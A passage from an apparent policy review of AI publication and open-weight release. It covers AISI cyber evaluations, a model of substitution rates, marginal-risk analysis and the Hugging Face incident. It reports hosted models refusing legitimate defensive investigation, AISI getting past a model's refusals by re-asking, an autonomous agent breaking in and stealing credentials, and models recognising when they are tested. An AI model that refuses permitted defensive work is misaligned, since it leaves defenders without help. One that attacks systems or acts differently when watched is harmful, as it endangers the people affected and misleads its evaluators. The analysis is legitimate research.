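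Defenders may also already have the knowledge that publication would give them. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on preventing misuse of its platform. If attackers use AI on Facebook, the company is probably among those most able to discover the techniques itself, so publication would help it least.

This argument works for a few large platforms. It works less well for defenders who lack research teams and whose requests hosted models sometimes refuse, such as maintainers of small software projects. Shevlane and Dafoe asked readers to consider all attackers, and the same standard should apply to defenders.

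*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates how soon other developers catch up. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It found that leading open models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

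AISI used 70 separate tasks and several simulated computer networks. One of the simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
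| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months for offensive hacking tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months for AI in general.

The open models were also cheap to run and did little to prevent misuse. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

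The estimate also does not predict when open models will match the large improvements that closed models made in April 2026. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer model, Kimi K3, shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code. The best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

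Withholding a closed model's weights therefore seems to delay attackers who depend on open models by several months, and perhaps longer after a large advance. Several months is enough time to write most software patches, but little time to change how the public uses the telephone.

But the gap measures how soon another developer publishes a comparable model, not how soon attackers would discover the knowledge themselves. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule that researchers should disregard what others are likely to publish, the gap is no reason to release a model. Defenders can still use it to estimate how long they have to prepare.

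### Who has to wait

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cited Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and turned these questions into a mathematical model. It assumes that a developer restricts an AI model and other people look for a substitute, for example by stealing the weights or using a foreign model. If each member of a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a member is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt). Releasing the AI model helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting.

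In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a restricted model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability. Restricting it gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

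Commey explicitly says that this is not enough to justify release. Opportunistic attackers have little chance of finding a substitute themselves, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. The harm from their misuse may exceed the benefit to defenders, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Any of the model's four policies, from permanent restriction to immediate release with few safeguards, can be best depending on the numbers. The baseline rates are assumptions, so anyone using the model to decide on a particular release would first have to measure the real rates for each group.

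### From a costly defence to a harmful publication

If a defence is slow or expensive, publication prevents less harm, possibly none. Publication makes security worse overall only if it also enables harm that attackers could not otherwise have done.

The argument about social habits therefore cannot show on its own that publishing AI research is harmful, because publication does harm only if attackers gain knowledge they would not otherwise have. The claim that publication protects less in AI than in software is easier to defend. Attackers can often find software flaws on their own, but few could make an original discovery in AI, so publication may help attackers more in AI than in software and help defenders less.

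Shevlane and Dafoe had only examples, for AI as for other fields, and examples can't show how often the harm of publishing outweighs the benefit. To estimate that, somebody would have to take a sample of AI publications with possible harmful uses and find out who used each one and for what. The authors asked for more research.

They also warned against treating AI as a single subject. Knowing how to build a lie detector may favour defence more or less than knowing how to build a robotic soldier or a program that poses as a human on a dating app. They advised judging a line of research rather than the whole field or a single paper. Work on generating images, for instance, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornography.

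Speech research has developed this way. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a system that other researchers built by connecting a language model and a speech synthesiser to a telephone line. In controlled experiments, it talked people into revealing sensitive information. Someone judging only the speech synthesiser could easily have missed this use.

The argument about social habits is weakest for AI hacking. An AI system that exploits software flaws attacks code, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered the easiest thing to repair at scale. The best measurements of how soon attackers could get a comparable model come from research on hacking, the area of AI misuse that most resembles computer security.

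## Objections from open-science and security researchers, 2024 to 2026

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covered every kind of publication, from a theoretical insight to a trained model. By 2024 people were arguing mainly about trained models, and developers who published weights no longer waited long after announcing a model. Commey points out that OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, whereas Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of Llama 3.1 and R1 on the day they announced the models.

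### Hosting a model instead of publishing it

Shevlane had come to think that choosing what to publish was too crude a way to prevent misuse. In *Structured Access* (2022), he proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it through a website or a programming interface.

His argument starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so publishing the file gives away both. Withholding part of the information works well for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but badly for know-how with many uses, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with their chatbot DialoGPT. They worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to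 produce any text. Users couldn't use the model until they found a replacement for that code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

Structured access requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed people to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. It could watch for violations, block users and change the rules later. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from training the safeguards away or building their own copy. These are hard to enforce on a user's own computer, so Shevlane preferred that developers host the model. He did not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, because anyone could modify the smaller models and they were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

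The obvious criticism is that hosting gives AI companies a lot of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, though the independent bodies were only a proposal. He also doubted that open release spreads power evenly, which is a fair point about some technologies. For example, an employee who downloads workplace surveillance software still can't use it on their boss.

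Structured access is attractive for security because it could let defenders use a capability that attackers could not. This works only if the developer can tell the two groups apart.

### Measuring marginal risk

The best-known defence of open weights came in February 2024 from 25 authors, some at organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should measure *marginal risk*, the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so does the internet.

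They cite Shevlane and Dafoe once, in passing, for the point that the balance between attackers and defenders can be unstable. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
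5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about one kind of misuse: targeted phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the analyses were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these studies could still be right but did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk.

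They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They also knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images, because people had used open models to make vast numbers of them and could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so withholding new ones would achieve little. They did think a crackdown on specially adapted models was feasible.

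Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By the summer of 2026, an open model could get about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network. Someone would have to redo the analysis with current models before relying on it.

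Much of the framework matches the 2020 factors. The second step covers what Shevlane and Dafoe called counterfactual possession, and the third and fifth cover the availability and cost of defences. Neither paper weighs the security effects against the other benefits of openness, so both leave the final decision open.

Shevlane and Dafoe differ from proponents of marginal-risk analysis on what to count as already available. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, researchers should ignore the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, but in a marginal-risk analysis that argument can be decisive. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. The first to release one adds a lot of risk, but the other four can then truthfully say that theirs add hardly any. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one release will change, but it gives every developer a reason to wait until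 another has released a model and then release their own.

### Choosing what to compare with

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. Researchers have since found that estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline, the situation with which they compare the new model.

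*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already asked whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems, its competitors' systems or no AI at all. It warned that if companies also included the systems they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. The same concern is essentially the reason for Shevlane and Dafoe's rule.

Another problem is that the baseline rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepted that comparing new models with existing ones can be informative, but called it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on such comparisons. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk can double after about 15 releases, even though each one passed the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warned that small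 increases can add up.

Some companies compare themselves with their rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score because its rules allow it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk relative to competitors' models. Other organisations use their own previous model or an earlier state of the world as the baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so their results are hard to compare.

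OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released in August 2025, show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work. Other leading open models did about as well, so by that comparison the release added little. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so someone who compared them with a world without AI could have objected to all of them.

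*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline without AI, which at least stays fixed, for a set of hacking scenarios that range from phishing to espionage. It estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI, then the risk if they all use it fully, and takes the difference. This measures what AI as a whole adds, so a developer would still need a second comparison to find out what releasing one particular model would change.

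Such measurements remain rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) repeats the complaint Kapoor and colleagues made nearly three years earlier, that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with a baseline. It adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough to establish the added risk, because users may later remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

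### The argument from computer security

Security researchers object more generally that secrecy makes systems worse. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) set out what AI researchers could learn from computer security's long experience with openness. They do not cite Shevlane and Dafoe, but they make the fullest case for the computer-security tradition that Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too readily.

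Hall and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs's principle but admit that hiding a good design can make an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on secrecy because designers who do so get a false sense of security and miss criticism that would have improved the design.

That criticism comes from what programmers call "many eyes", the idea that if enough people examine a system, somebody will notice each flaw. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods this way, requiring candidates to publish their designs in full and inviting everyone to attack them. But Hall and colleagues, citing the security expert Bruce Schneier, note that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix what they find.

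Hall and colleagues also defend papers that describe attacks. An attacker may find a flaw even if nobody publishes it, and publishing an attack shows other designers what to avoid. Their best example is anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to publish records about people's web searches, films and health after removing the names. Some researchers had warned that this was unsafe, but organisations became more careful only after other researchers identified real people in the data. The attacks also encouraged work on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person.

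The authors concede that an attack paper should offer more than the attack, such as a way to prevent it, and that most security researchers favour disclosure in stages. They also accept that AI differs from ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so it can be unclear whether to notify the developer, the owner of the data or the people described in it. Publishing the measure that a system optimises may help people to game it, and they know of no good parallel in security.

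Their argument is strongest for flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data. The developer of a hosted model can fix such a flaw for everyone at once. But no one can make sure that every copy of an open-weight model gets the fix, as the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted, so publishing an attack on an open model may leave many users exposed.

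Hall and colleagues only briefly discuss Shevlane and Dafoe's subject, the use of a working AI system to harm others. They compare AI with encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which criminals use but which also protect dissidents and journalists. They call the parallel limited and say the right policy depends on context.

### Counting attack and defence papers

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026), Youqian Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. Of the 1,162 papers left after removing duplicates, 644 were mainly about attacks and 518 mainly about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 at those devoted to AI. These counts are relevant to Shevlane and Dafoe's question because, if publishing attacks leads to better defences, one might expect researchers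 to publish plenty of defences too.

Zhang blames peer review. Reviewers require an attack to succeed only once, perhaps under favourable conditions, but expect a defence to survive many different attacks without slowing the system down. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private, so defence may look weaker in the literature than it is.

The overall ratio is modest and depends on which reviews Zhang chose. One review of attacks cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of defences with mathematical guarantees cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The counts also don't measure whether publication makes anyone safer, since one good defence may stop many attacks. Zhang does not cite Shevlane and Dafoe, and studied attacks on AI systems, such as altered images that fool a classifier, rather than the misuse of AI. Still, the overall count is a reason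 to doubt that publishing attacks will by itself produce usable defences. Zhang also considers that good defences may already exist but be too costly or awkward to install, in which case more papers would not help much.

### How much a release adds for each side

Commey's model, which turns two of the 2020 factors into rates, also allows for a release being more useful to one side than to the other. If an AI model's usefulness to a group is *q* and the group's members find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, a release adds on average

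*q* · e^(−λ*t*)

to what each member can do after *t* years. The table gives three examples after one year. The model is equally useful to both sides (*q* = 1) in the first two, and five times as useful to attackers in the third.

| Example | Attackers' λ | Defenders' λ | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
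| Attackers find substitutes faster, but the model is more useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The attackers in the table are sophisticated. Casual attackers, whose λ is close to zero, would gain almost the full value of *q* in every case.

Commey also calculates when a defender-first window is worth having. Selected defenders finish putting their protection in place at a rate of μ per year, and the public gets the model after τ years. The chance that a defender is ready before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

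μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. The first part is the chance that the defender would win a race without a time limit, and the second is the chance that somebody wins before the window closes. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4), a one-year window works only 11% of the time. Making it longer hardly helps, because even an unlimited window would work only one time in nine. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, the same one-year window works about 70% of the time. A company that announces such a window should therefore say how fast the recipients can act, and the software maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down in 2026 were evidently not very fast.

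All these rates are illustrative, and the preferred policy changes with the range of values Commey allows. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not the odds that a policy is right. The model is most useful as a list of what to measure before a release.

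### Hugging Face's incident response

That list includes how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. In July 2026, hosted models refused such work for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread to several internal networks over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to use AI models to reconstruct a break-in from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but these blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its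 own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the break-in.

Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this drawback of structured access in 2024. They wrote that looking for software flaws with a closed model is not necessarily misuse, so its developer would have trouble separating legitimate users from malicious ones. One possible answer, already part of Shevlane's proposal, is to vet users and give trusted ones wider access. Commey suggests an emergency mode along these lines, in which identified investigators could bypass the usual refusals under supervision.

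One incident cannot show how often such refusals happen or how much damage they do. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed or how long it would have taken to get permission from a provider. The company is also far better equipped than most victims. It had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, which a small hospital would probably not have. One defender's success also does not show how much the same open model helps attackers elsewhere.

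Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. An open model is the easiest way to do that today, but Commey notes that the model does not have to be public. A developer could give vetted defenders a private copy, though each copy would add to the risk of theft.
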